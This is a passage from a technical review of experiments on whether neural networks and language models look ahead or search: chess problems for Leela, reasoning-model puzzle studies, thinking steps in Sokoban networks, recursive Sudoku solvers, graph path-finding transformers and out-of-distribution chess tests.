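In chess, the number of moves to checkmate is a natural measure of depth. Jenner and colleagues reported look-ahead in Leela's network, and in 2024 a sceptic tested this claim with chess compositions, which are problems designed to be hard to solve at sight. The sceptic collected 193,704 problems from the website of a German association for chess composition, checked the solutions with Stockfish, and kept the 1,895 in which White has only one winning move. Of these, 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

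The network, working without its usual tree search, found the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. It solved the longer mates more often, though they should have been much harder if it was searching. With 30 options per move, a mate in two, which spans three moves counting Black's reply, has about 27,000 lines, and a mate in four, which spans seven, has about 22 billion. The network also estimates each side's winning chances. It gave White about 40% on average on the problems it solved, whatever the length of the mate, and about 30% on those it failed, whereas a player who had seen the forced mate would put the figure near 100%.

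These results are strong evidence against exhaustive search as the source of the correct moves, but weaker evidence against look-ahead along one or two promising lines, because mate length was not the only thing that varied. The sceptic suspected that short problems have more surprising first moves, since the composer has fewer later moves to make ingenious. If so, longer problems would require deeper search, but their first moves would also be easier to guess.

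Jenner replied that many of the problems were probably too hard for the network, and that it got the first move right partly by luck, because the move looked natural. He and his colleagues had discarded puzzles that a much weaker network also solved, so that a correct answer was evidence that the network had noticed a tactic that wasn't obvious. The sceptic had considered such a filter but worried about the opposite complaint, that it would select exactly the problems these networks are bad at. To address both worries, one could group problems by how highly a weak network ranks the winning move, and compare short and long mates within each group.

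By the end, Jenner and the sceptic held similar views. Jenner thought it plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of Leela's strength. The sceptic accepted that the results also fit an account in which Leela relies mostly on pattern recognition and look-ahead occasionally helps.

### Puzzles that models solve in writing

A language model that writes out its reasoning can store intermediate results in the text, so it doesn't have to finish a search in one forward pass. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how far this ability extends by making four puzzles steadily larger. The Tower of Hanoi requires moving a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one. Checker jumping swaps two groups of checkers along a line. In river crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor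 may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. Blocks world rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues tested models that included OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and compared the last two with counterparts that answer without long reasoning. They analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and used simulators to check every move. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens, or word fragments. Long reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond some size every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. This collapse began at seven or eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi and mostly at three pairs on river crossing, which need only 11 moves. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote less, although they were well below their length limits. The researchers concluded that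 the models lack general problem-solving ability.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the failures on the design of the experiments. River crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted failures on such cases. In Tower of Hanoi, at about ten tokens per move, a full solution fits in 64,000 tokens only up to about 12 disks. Lawsen conceded that most models failed well below that size, and suggested that they had chosen to stop early. When he asked several models for a short program that solves 15 disks, nearly all the answers were correct, though he ran few trials. Such programs are standard teaching examples, so a model can reproduce one from memory without planning.

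In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and river crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They also pointed out that the errors come early. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of the 255 required, far from any output limit. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether output limits explained the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still failed from about eight disks, so the length of the answer can explain only part of the collapse.

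A more basic problem is that extra disks make the Tower of Hanoi's solution longer but not deeper in the sense used here. A fixed rule solves the puzzle by alternating two kinds of turn. The first moves the smallest disk one peg along in a constant direction, and the second makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. The rule uses only the current position and which kind of turn it is, so a pure heuristic could play perfectly with any number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues found that the collapse came at about the same point when they put a solution algorithm in the prompt, which suggests that the difficulty was carrying out a long solution.

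Compounding errors can make such a failure look sudden. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model solves the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks (255 moves) 77% of the time, with ten disks (1,023 moves) 36% of the time and with twelve disks (4,095 moves) only 2% of the time. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and found sharp drops in performance. They overlooked the effect of compounding errors when they took these drops as a sign of brittle heuristics, assuming that real algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually. But their own formula for success on the Tower of Hanoi produces an abrupt fall, and so does an exhaustive search that exceeds its budget.

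*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) directly supports the view that errors accumulate. It shuffled the disk labels to rule out memorised solutions and asked for increasingly long opening sequences from a ten-disk puzzle. The decline in accuracy fitted a build-up of small random errors. One of Shojaee and colleagues' findings fits less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten disks, but before move 50 with twelve. A constant error rate per move would put the first mistake at about the same place in both, so the extra disks apparently also made each move less reliable.

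River crossing shows even more clearly that size can be a misleading measure of difficulty. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved cases with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. These cases take 197 crossings but no look-ahead, because two complete pairs can cross, one can bring the boat back, and the cycle can repeat without ever separating an actor from the right agent. The hardest cases had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the solver has to split pairs up, and few sequences of crossings are safe.

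Some later systems avoid producing one long answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that completed a Tower of Hanoi task of more than a million moves without a mistake. The system called a language model separately for each move and gave it only the information needed for that move. It repeated each call until one answer led by a set number of votes. If a model is right with probability *p* and has one likely wrong answer, a margin of *k* votes reduces its error rate to about ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*. At 99% accuracy and a margin of four, that is about one error in 100 million moves. Relatively small models without long reasoning were sufficient. Making over a million correct moves in a row is therefore not evidence that a system compares possible futures.

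The same method works less well on checker jumping. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) supplied the solution strategy and found that most moves were almost free of errors, but GPT-5.2 and o4-mini got a few hard ones wrong more than half the time. Voting cannot correct these errors because most of the votes are wrong. Pushkin and Abbé therefore had the model write out the next eight moves whenever its votes disagreed, so that a bad move could be detected from its consequences. This way, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers on each side, which take 323 moves. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, the models' accuracy had collapsed at around four checkers a side, or 24 moves. The hard moves also differed between models, so they are not simply the deepest points of the puzzle.

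Of the original four puzzles, blocks world comes closest to a real test of search. As Lawsen noted, finding a solution is easy, but finding the shortest one is computationally hard in general. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro succeed on block-stacking problems, and that Gemini 3 Pro still does well when the problem is disguised. Summaries of its written reasoning resemble a depth-first search through a tower to find which blocks must move before the one it needs. If the summaries are accurate, much of the search happens in the text, so the model's success on larger puzzles does not show how far ahead it can search in one forward pass.

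## Experiments that change the time available to compute

A gain from extra computing time is better evidence of search if the amount of time needed depends on depth. Suppose a network traces consequences across a board at *r* squares per thinking step (an extra round of computation before it must act), and can trace *a* squares without any. If the fact that decides its first move lies *L* squares away, it needs about

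(*L* − *a*) / *r*

thinking steps, rounded up. With *a* = 2 and *r* = 4, a fact 6 squares away takes one step and a fact 14 squares away takes three. Now take a network that starts each puzzle with a blank memory and needs two rounds to settle before its heuristics work properly. It also gains from thinking steps, but it needs two of them at every distance.

A safer way to look for this pattern than comparing the gains on deep and shallow problems is to measure how many thinking steps the network needs at each depth to reach a fixed success rate, such as half of the problems. A network that already solves 98% of the shallow problems can gain at most two percentage points on them.

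### Thinking steps in Sokoban

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the test, along with the DRC network, in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. They proposed judging planning by behaviour, and expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra time. To test the last of these, they prevented the trained network from moving for up to ten steps at the start of each Sokoban level, while it kept computing on the unchanged board. Five networks each attempted the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, and the extra steps raised their success by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory is not laid out like the board, did not improve.

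The choice of levels probably favoured this result. To build the medium set, Guez and colleagues kept levels that a smaller DRC had failed ten times with its memory wiped before every action. That network could not carry a calculation from one action to the next, so the levels it failed probably include many where doing so helps. The result also gives no evidence about depth, and any process that takes time to settle could have produced it.

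In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network. Six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, but the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. Levels that the network first solved with more thinking steps had longer optimal solutions on average. Long solutions don't always require deep look-ahead, but the network's mistakes suggest that these levels often did. On levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but failed without them, its failed attempts put the first box on a target about four steps too early, which could make the rest of the level impossible.

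A smaller DRC, which runs a single layer once per action, also solved more levels when given extra thinking steps. Unlike with the larger DRC, the levels that took it more steps did not have longer solutions. A network can therefore benefit from extra steps even when the number it needs is unrelated to solution length.

Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the number of thinking steps the network needed with the number of positions expanded by A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly expands the position with the lowest total of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining. Their version estimated the remaining moves by adding up the distance from each box to its nearest target, ignoring walls. The number of positions A* expands measures how hard a level is for a search that takes positions one at a time, and it barely correlated with the number of thinking steps.

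They cited this result, with low confidence, as a reason to doubt that the network generates several plans and picks the best. I think it counts only against a step-by-step search that uses the same distance estimate as A*, because the thinking time of a parallel search depends on depth and would not track A*'s count either.

More thinking time sometimes hurt performance. The network solved one level when given up to 16 thinking steps but failed it when given 32 or more. A search that kept the best plan found so far would not lose a solution this way. The network never had to wait that long during training, so its memory may have drifted into states it had not learned to use.

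Extra time did not fix every failure, either. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output stage so that it could play on larger boards, then tested it on levels where boxes must move through zig-zag lanes. It solved these levels on boards up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones, however much time it had to compute. A process that reliably traced a path a few squares per step would eventually have reached the end.

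### Pacing in circles

The network also takes extra time without being made to, sometimes walking in a loop back to where it started without touching a box, even though every move carries a penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such loops on medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps.

Three experiments suggest that most of the loops serve to gain time rather than being wasted moves. Forcing six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. In another test, the researchers stopped the network just before each loop and held it still for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, its moves then matched those it had originally made after the loop for at least 30 steps. They also retrained the network with an option to stand still at a lower penalty than moving. The lower this penalty was, the more often standing still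 replaced walking in loops, while the total number of steps spent on the two stayed roughly constant.

Pacing shows that the network's computation benefits from extra time, but not what kind of computation it is. A learned rule could trigger a pause whenever a board looks complicated, and any slow process would benefit from the delay. Pacing also complicates the thinking-step test, since a network with no forced thinking steps may still take some of its own by pacing. One remedy is to use boards where a tempting first move leads to failure.

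### The corridor experiment

Bush and colleagues built levels of this kind by hand. Each has a corridor with a single entrance and, at the far end, a box and a target. A second target is on the entrance square, with a second box right beside it. The network starts next to that box and can push it onto the target in one move for an immediate reward. But the box then blocks the entrance, so the network can never reach the far end and can't solve the level. To solve it, the network has to push the box out of the way and enter the corridor.

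The corridors were 2, 6, 10 or 14 squares long, and the network had between zero and five thinking steps. To solve at least half of the levels, it needed no thinking steps at length 2, one at length 6, two at length 10 and three at length 14. The paper gives the second length as 4 when it reports this result, but it describes no corridors of that length, so 4 is almost certainly a mistake for 6. The number of levels is also uncertain. The paper reports 80 per length, made by reflecting and rotating 8 originals, but a square board has only 8 orientations, which would give 64.

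These figures match the formula above with *a* = 2 and *r* = 4. Any speed from just under 3 to just under 6 squares per thinking step would also fit, because the experiment used only whole steps and four lengths.

The time signals take to cross the board does not easily explain the delay. Each layer passes information to neighbouring squares, including walls, and the network runs nine layers' worth of computation before every action. The playable area is only 8 by 8 squares, so information from any square can reach any other before the first move. A heuristic that only had to detect a box at the far end would need no thinking steps, however long the corridor. A 14-square corridor has to bend to fit on the board, and the time needed grew with the length of the path through it.

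The result also counts against the explanation that the network just needs time to settle, since settling would take the same number of steps at every corridor length. Instead, some process seems to move along the corridor. The plans that Bush and colleagues read from the network's internal activity are consistent with this. In the 14-square examples they display, the planned path grows backward from the far box, and the planned first push changes once the path reaches the entrance.

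This is good evidence that the network looks ahead but weaker evidence that it searches, because a corridor has only one route, which the network could trace without comparing alternatives. The evidence also comes from only a handful of level designs, since rotated and reflected copies of a level are not independent puzzles.

### Sudden answers in Sudoku

Other networks gain far more from extra time than the DRC does, but there is less sign that they use it in an orderly process. Like DT-Net, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) repeatedly applies the same block of computation to an internal state. After training on variations of 1,000 extremely hard Sudoku puzzles, it solved 55% of new ones. Sudoku involves no actions with consequences, so these results are evidence about what extra time does, but only indirect evidence about planning.

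In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) measured the HRM's error after each round. The error fell smoothly when averaged over many puzzles, but on a single puzzle it typically dropped a little, stayed level for many rounds and then suddenly fell to zero.

An average can easily hide such jumps. If every puzzle had a 10% chance of being solved in each round, the share solved would be 41% after five rounds, 65% after ten and 88% after twenty, even though no single answer improved gradually. Similarly, a smooth rise in the number of Sokoban levels solved doesn't show what happens within a level.

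The HRM can also settle on a wrong answer. In the example that Ren and Liu analysed most closely, the wrong grid broke few of Sudoku's rules, but moving from it towards the solution meant breaking more of them first. The network sometimes leaves such an answer after many rounds and sometimes never leaves. Ren and Liu concluded that it guesses, keeping the first stable answer it finds.

Ren and Liu supported their view that the network guesses by giving it more attempts. Swapping digits throughout a Sudoku, such as every 3 for a 7 and every 7 for a 3, produces an equivalent puzzle. Taking a majority vote among the answers to nine relabelled copies raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. A vote among ten versions of the network saved during training raised it from 55.0% to 64.2%. Combining both methods with a change to the training data brought accuracy to 96.9%. They think the number of attempts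 would matter less to a system that reasoned its way to the answer.

The gain from relabelling the digits is stronger evidence against search than the sudden jumps are. A sound solver should do equally well whichever digit is called 3, but the HRM's success clearly depended on the labels. Search can produce sudden jumps too. A program that tries digits and backtracks has no correct grid until the moment it finds one, and in the corridor levels the planned first push changes abruptly even though the path behind it has been growing for several rounds.

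The HRM sometimes got a puzzle with only one empty cell wrong in every round, and on very easy puzzles it kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time. The training data offer a simpler explanation for these failures than the lack of a real method. The network had trained only on extremely hard puzzles, so it had little practice at leaving a nearly finished grid alone. When Ren and Liu added copies of the training puzzles with some of the blanks filled in, the failures on easy puzzles disappeared. Accuracy on hard puzzles rose only to 59.9%, so most of the wrong answers there had another cause.

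Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, ran Tiny Recursive Models, smaller relatives of the HRM, for 512 rounds instead of the usual 16. The share of 1,000 hard Sudokus that the models solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for one design and from 74.4% to 91.9% for another. Most failures at 16 rounds were therefore unfinished computations.

Yet the time needed was almost unrelated to how much searching a puzzle requires. The dataset Krishna and colleagues used rates each puzzle's difficulty by the number of times a conventional solver has to backtrack. Among the puzzles the first network eventually solved, the correlation between this rating and solving time was −0.097, so it tended to solve puzzles that need more backtracking very slightly sooner. The puzzles it never solved had a median of 20 backtracks, against 27 for those it solved within 16 rounds.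 As with A*, the count depends partly on the particular solver used, and all the puzzles came from a list of especially hard ones. Even so, a network that backtracked in a similar way should have shown some link between the rating and solving time.

Pure guessing does not fit these results perfectly either. The first network had 408 unsolved puzzles after 16 rounds and solved 68 of them, a sixth, in the next 16. If every puzzle had kept the same chance of being solved, only one or two would have remained after 512 rounds. But 125 remained, so some puzzles take the network far longer than others.

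Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*. In several networks of this type, they found that the internal state lingers near answers that are almost right, such as Sudoku grids with a repeated digit or maze routes that run into a dead end. A tiny change to the starting state can lengthen the solving time by orders of magnitude, because it sends the network past a different set of these traps. They found a stronger effect on harder problems. However, their main comparison measures difficulty by the number of rounds the networks themselves take, so it cannot show that puzzles that are hard by an outside standard take longer.

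### Controls that separate search, guessing and slow rules

A gain from time may come from search, from repeated guessing or from a heuristic that converges slowly. Splitting the time into separate runs would expose guessing. Suppose a network has a fixed chance *q* of hitting on the answer in each round. One run of 48 rounds and three fresh runs of 16 then have the same chance of at least one success:

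1 − (1 − *q*)^48

If the network tends to get trapped, the three fresh runs should do better than the long one, because each may avoid the trap. A network that traces a path should do worse with the fresh runs, because in a corridor that takes three thinking steps, three runs of one step each would all stop short.

The fresh runs must differ in some way that doesn't affect the problem, or they will repeat the same computation. In Sudoku, relabelling the digits does this, and the HRM improves as either guessing or trapping would predict. For Sokoban, experimenters could rotate and reflect the board. Bush and colleagues' levels already come in several orientations, but the published success rates combine them. If a level needs the same number of thinking steps in every orientation, the network is probably tracing the corridor, while wide variation would suggest guessing.

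The corridor levels also lack a control for greed. The tempting push is always wrong in them, so a network that just became less likely to take quick rewards as time passed would also succeed more often. This explanation seems contrived, because the change would have to take longer in levels with longer corridors, but it is easy to test directly. Experimenters could leave the walls as they are and move the far box and its target out of the corridor, so that plugging the entrance does no harm. A network that works out consequences should then make the tempting push however much time it has to compute, while one that only becomes less likely to take quick rewards would start to avoid it.

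A slowly converging heuristic is harder to rule out. Dead-end filling, the rule that DT-Net appears to follow in mazes, also needs more rounds for longer passages, works in any orientation and fails if each run is too short. A similar rule in Sokoban might start from the far box and mark each square as needed if the next square along the corridor is needed. This rule would reproduce the corridor results without comparing alternatives.

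To distinguish such a rule from search, the level must offer a real choice. One version would give the corridor two entrances, one with a much longer route than the other, and let the first push block either one. A rule that only marks connected squares would treat the entrances alike, while a search that compares route lengths would keep the entrance with the shorter route open. A different test would add a few short dead-end side passages to a corridor of fixed length. Only a search that explores one branch at a time should then need more thinking steps.

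## Experiments that recombine familiar subgoals

A problem can become unfamiliar without getting bigger if all its parts occurred in training but never together. A search should still solve it, because it can join known steps in any order, while a heuristic that covers only whole combinations should do worse as those combinations become rarer in training.

Heuristics can also combine, which weakens this prediction. Suppose a Sokoban level has three boxes in separate corners, and the network has a learned rule for each kind of corner that works 95% of the time. It then solves the level 86% of the time (0.95³), even if those three corners never appeared together in training, so success on such a level is not evidence of search. New combinations are informative when the subgoals interfere, so that the right way to pursue one depends on another. In the corridor levels, for example, putting the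 nearer box on its target cut off the farther one.

### The Sussman anomaly

The classic case of interference, named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman, comes from blocks world. Block C stands on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Each move takes one block with nothing on top of it and puts it on the table or on another clear block.

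The goal has two parts, A on B and B on C, and a solver that finishes either one first has to undo it later. A solver that starts with A on B moves C to the table and puts A on B. A is now on top of B, so the solver has to take A off, put B on C and put A back, which makes five moves in all. A solver that starts with B on C achieves that part in one move, but A is then at the bottom of the pile. It has to take B off, move C to the table, put B back on C and put A on B, which also makes five moves.

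The shortest solution moves C to the table, B onto C, and then A onto B. The first move clears A, which serves the subgoal of A on B. The second completes the subgoal of B on C, and the third returns to A on B. A search finds this sequence easily, since three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements. A network that pursues one subgoal at a time may still get the first move right, because it would make the same move if it were pursuing only A on B. A test using this puzzle should therefore score the second move.

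However, a simple heuristic can also solve the anomaly. It builds the tower from the bottom up, moving obstructing blocks to the table and putting each block in its final place once everything beneath it is in place. This rule produces the three-move solution without predicting the result of any move. Solving the anomaly is therefore evidence that a system does not treat the subgoals separately, but it is not strong evidence for search. The evidence for search is weaker still for a language model, whose training data may include the solution from a textbook.

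### Joining path segments never seen together

A blocks-world solution is a path through a graph whose points are arrangements of blocks and whose links are legal moves. In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied planning as path-finding in a graph. They generated random graphs of 100 to 500 points with one-way links, and trained transformers on written routes, each preceded by its start and target. The transformers then had to write routes for start-target pairs missing from the training data. Unlike in the star-graph experiments, the input did not list the links, so a transformer had to store the graph in its weights.

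For a simplified transformer with one layer, the researchers worked out what training would teach it. The network gives each possible next point *k* a score that is the sum of two learned numbers:

score(*k*) = *M*(current point, *k*) + *V*(target, *k*)

Training makes *M* high if some training route goes directly from the current point to *k*, and *V* high if *k* lies on some training route to the target. The network therefore tends to step to a neighbour that was on a training route to the target. This is a heuristic because the network rates the next point using the current point and the target, without following the route any further.

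In real one-layer transformers trained on graphs of 100 points, *M* closely matched the true links. *V* was high only for points on training routes. It was about as low for other points that could reach the target as for points that could not. The networks had learned the individual links but had not combined them to infer what else was reachable. Transformers with up to six layers also did much worse on pairs that required joining several segments.

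Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) measured this failure in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*. They trained one-layer transformers on graphs of 100 points, using every individual link and routes for a tenth of the connected pairs. They then grouped the test pairs by the number of links from the start to the nearest point that had appeared in training on a route to the target. The second column of results is for a version that also learned to predict the point after next.

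| Links from the start to a point seen on a route to the target | Usual training | Also predicting the point after next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% | 94.6% |
| 1 | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| 2 | 63.8% | 72.6% |
| 3 or more | 30.8% | 43.8% |

A search that used the links accurately should have done about equally well in every row. Even the 63.8% in the third row could be reached without any joining. A network two links away has no useful value of *V*, but it may still step to a suitable neighbour by luck and then follow its usual rule. The first step would need to be lucky about 74% of the time (0.638 / 0.866), which is plausible in a graph with many alternative routes.

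The comparison does not control for how much the network trained on each target. A start is most likely to be far from any recorded point when few training routes lead to its target. The network has then probably trained less on that target, which could account for part of the decline.

Predicting the point after next helps because it lets the network combine links during training. Suppose *k* links to *k*′, and only *k*′ has appeared on a route to the target. In the analysis by Zhong and colleagues, the network's errors in predicting *k*′ raise *V* for *k*, so it learns that the target is also reachable from *k*. When the trained network writes a route, it still picks one point at a time from its stored scores.

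Reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its own attempts, can take this further. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, first proved that ordinary training on example routes only teaches a network how often each next point followed a given current point and target. For combinations that never occurred, any behaviour fits the training data equally well. They then analysed Q-learning, which trains a network to predict future reward, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for every impossible step. If training keeps exploring all the options, the score of each next point settles at

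*A* + *R* − 1

where *A* is 1 if the link exists and 0 otherwise, and *R* is 1 if the target is reachable from that point and 0 otherwise. A network with these scores could join familiar segments perfectly, but it would do so by consulting a complete table of what is reachable from where. Perfect recombination is therefore compatible with a heuristic.

Repeated attempts can also make up for a network's failure to join segments. Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, trained transformers to write a stop symbol after an impossible step. When the symbol appeared, an outside program discarded the attempt and started again. With their largest network, this procedure produced valid routes for 98.9% to 99.7% of pairs, depending on graph size, and averaged fewer than 1.1 attempts per pair. A network without the symbol produced valid routes for 95.0%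 to 98.3% of pairs.

On harder pairs, retrying could hide a serious weakness. A network that succeeds on 30.8% of independent attempts has a 97.5% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. If the outside program recognises valid routes, the whole system will look almost perfect at joining segments, although the network has learned nothing new. A test of the network itself should therefore count only its first attempt.

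### Stitching in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning researchers call the joining of separate experiences stitching. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, defined it as reaching a goal from a start when both appeared in training but never in the same run. They found that most of the pairs of starts and goals tested in a popular set of maze tasks had appeared together in the training data, so a good score did not require stitching.

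In new datasets built for the experiment, each agent that supplied training data stayed within its own region of a maze. The tests then required trips between regions. Two methods that learn to imitate recorded actions, given a goal, did badly. Ten times as much data barely helped the transformer-based method, and extra layers made no difference.

Changing the goals in the training data did help. For each recorded run towards a goal, Ghugare and colleagues found another run that passed close to that goal and took a later point on the second run as the new goal. This improved performance on unseen pairs by a factor of up to 2.5. As with the route-writing transformers, the gain came from joining the segments before the network had to act.

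Other methods can join segments without altered data. Temporal-difference learning updates the rating of each situation using the network's own rating of the next one. If one run goes from P to Q and another from Q to R, the value of reaching R can spread back through Q to P. Monte Carlo methods learn only from what followed within the same run, so researchers had generally expected them not to join segments from different runs.

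Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, tested this expectation in a simplified relative of Sokoban. The agent lifts boxes and puts them down on a board with no inner walls, so it can undo any mistake. In one test, on a 6 by 6 board, the agents learned to move boxes from one quarter of the board to an adjacent quarter and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, a temporal-difference agent was nearly perfect, while two Monte Carlo agents did much worse than in training. The temporal-difference agent also did worse as the researchers added boxes, and with four boxes it never succeeded.

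Learned heuristics could explain this failure, but so could a search whose learned model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar boards. The boxes in this test hardly interfere with one another, and the difficulty comes from unfamiliar arrangements along the way. In training, the boxes only had to move between two adjacent quarters, so carrying one box to the opposite quarter while the others are still at the start creates an arrangement the agent has never seen. A search with an accurate model would be unaffected.

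A second test kept every situation familiar. On a 5 by 5 board with three boxes, one box always started on its target in training, so the agents only had to move two. In the test they had to move all three. Temporal-difference agents did almost as well as in training, and most Monte Carlo agents' performance dropped only slightly. Bigger networks narrowed the remaining gaps.

The benefit of size seems to contradict Ghugare and colleagues, but they scaled up a network that imitated a fixed set of runs, whereas Bortkiewicz and colleagues scaled up networks that rate actions and learn from newly gathered experience. Neither design includes a search when the agent acts. Bortkiewicz and colleagues' agents pick actions at random, favouring those with high ratings. A rating that carries over to three boxes is enough to explain their success, although the experiment does not rule out some look-ahead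 inside the network.

In Sokoban, unlike this simplified version, subgoals can interfere with each other, because boxes can block one another and some pushes are irreversible. Bush and colleagues trained their DRC network on levels with four boxes, then trained simple decoders to predict from its internal activity which way a box would next leave each square. In one example, the decoded plan switches the left-most box from one target to another. In a second, the plan changes from a tempting route that cannot work to a longer one. These are selected examples, but they show the kind of revision that interfering subgoals require.

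Levels with a fifth or sixth box also test recombination. Each push is familiar, but more boxes compete for the same passages and targets. Success is more informative when the extra boxes share a route with the others than when they are in a separate corner. Removing the agent from the board is a narrower test. A rule that starts from the agent's position would have no input, but a process that traces routes between boxes and targets could still form a plan.

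### Unfamiliar chess positions

Chess allows a similar test on a larger scale, because pieces can appear in combinations that never occurred in training while still moving as usual. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to copy the moves of the engine Stockfish. They first removed every position in which a side had more of some piece than it starts with, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions made up less than half a percent of the data.

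They then tested the network on such positions and on even stranger ones. Some had the back-row pieces shuffled at the start, as in the variant Chess960. In the most extreme, White had 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights, and the only other pieces were the two kings.

| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
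| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with too many of one piece | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network found the whole solution to 54.7% of puzzles with an unfamiliar set of pieces and 58.8% of puzzles with a familiar set. With 1,000 puzzles in each group, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the network were equally good at both. The unfamiliar puzzles had slightly shorter solutions, averaging 3.4 moves instead of 3.7, which may have hidden part of a real difference. Even if the difference is real, the network did not need to have seen the exact combination of pieces to solve a puzzle.

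The lower scores on game positions are harder to interpret because a network can disagree with Stockfish without playing badly. A player with three queens, for example, may have many winning moves. Each puzzle has only one good move at almost every step, so disagreeing with Stockfish there is usually a mistake.

The same problem affects the boards crowded with knights and rooks, where White may have 60 to 80 legal moves. A random move would match Stockfish's first choice between 1% and 2% of the time, so the network's 2.0% is close to chance. That indicates a breakdown in its preferences, but counting how often it goes on to win would better measure how much its play has worsened.

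These results involve three abilities that are easy to confuse when a single score measures them together. The first is knowing the rules, which can be tested directly by checking whether the network's moves are legal. This transferred well, and the only illegal moves on the unfamiliar puzzles involved pinned pieces, which cannot move without exposing their own king. The second is adapting strategy to choose a good move on an unfamiliar board, which transferred well to the puzzles but apparently not to the most extreme boards. The third is search, which is one possible way of adapting. A network can know the rules without searching, just as the transformers in *ALPINE* learned the links in a graph without joining them into new routes.

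Failure on the most extreme boards does not rule out search either. If a network predicted moves on those boards no more reliably than it chose legal ones (90.2% of the time), only about 60% of its five-move lines would be legal throughout (0.902⁵). A search that relied on such predictions would often go wrong.

Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish, a program that certainly searches. The network was rated 115 points above the level-2 version in standard chess but 124 points below it in Chess960. One would expect this reversal if the network relied more than Stockfish on patterns from ordinary games, since Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position.

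On the site Lichess, where the network played people as well as programs, its ratings in the two games were almost equal, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also lose the benefit of memorised openings in Chess960. Playing only against people would therefore have hidden most of the network's difficulty in Chess960.

### Equally familiar parts, different interactions

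A cleaner test would make every part equally familiar and vary only how the parts interact. In Sokoban, experimenters could divide the board with a wall that has an upper and a lower gap. The left half contains a box that the agent can immediately push onto its target, which lies in one of the gaps. Inner walls in the right half force a second box through one of the gaps. Pushing the first box onto its target right away makes the level unsolvable if the second box needs the same gap, but is the best first move if the second box needs the other gap.

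Twenty layouts for each half of the board, ten for each gap, make 400 levels. The quick push is right in 200 of them. The experimenters could train the network on 320 levels and test it on the other 80, splitting them so that each layout appears in 16 training levels and the quick push is right in eight of those. Neither half of the board alone would then help predict whether the quick push is right. Solutions should also be about as long in levels where the quick push is right as in levels where it is wrong.

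Separate rules for the two halves cannot solve this problem. Suppose the network adds a rating *f* for the left half to a rating *g* for the right half, and makes the quick push when the total is high enough. Writing *U* for a layout that uses the upper gap and *L* for one that uses the lower gap,

[*f*(*U*) + *g*(*U*)] + [*f*(*L*) + *g*(*L*)] = [*f*(*U*) + *g*(*L*)] + [*f*(*L*) + *g*(*U*)]

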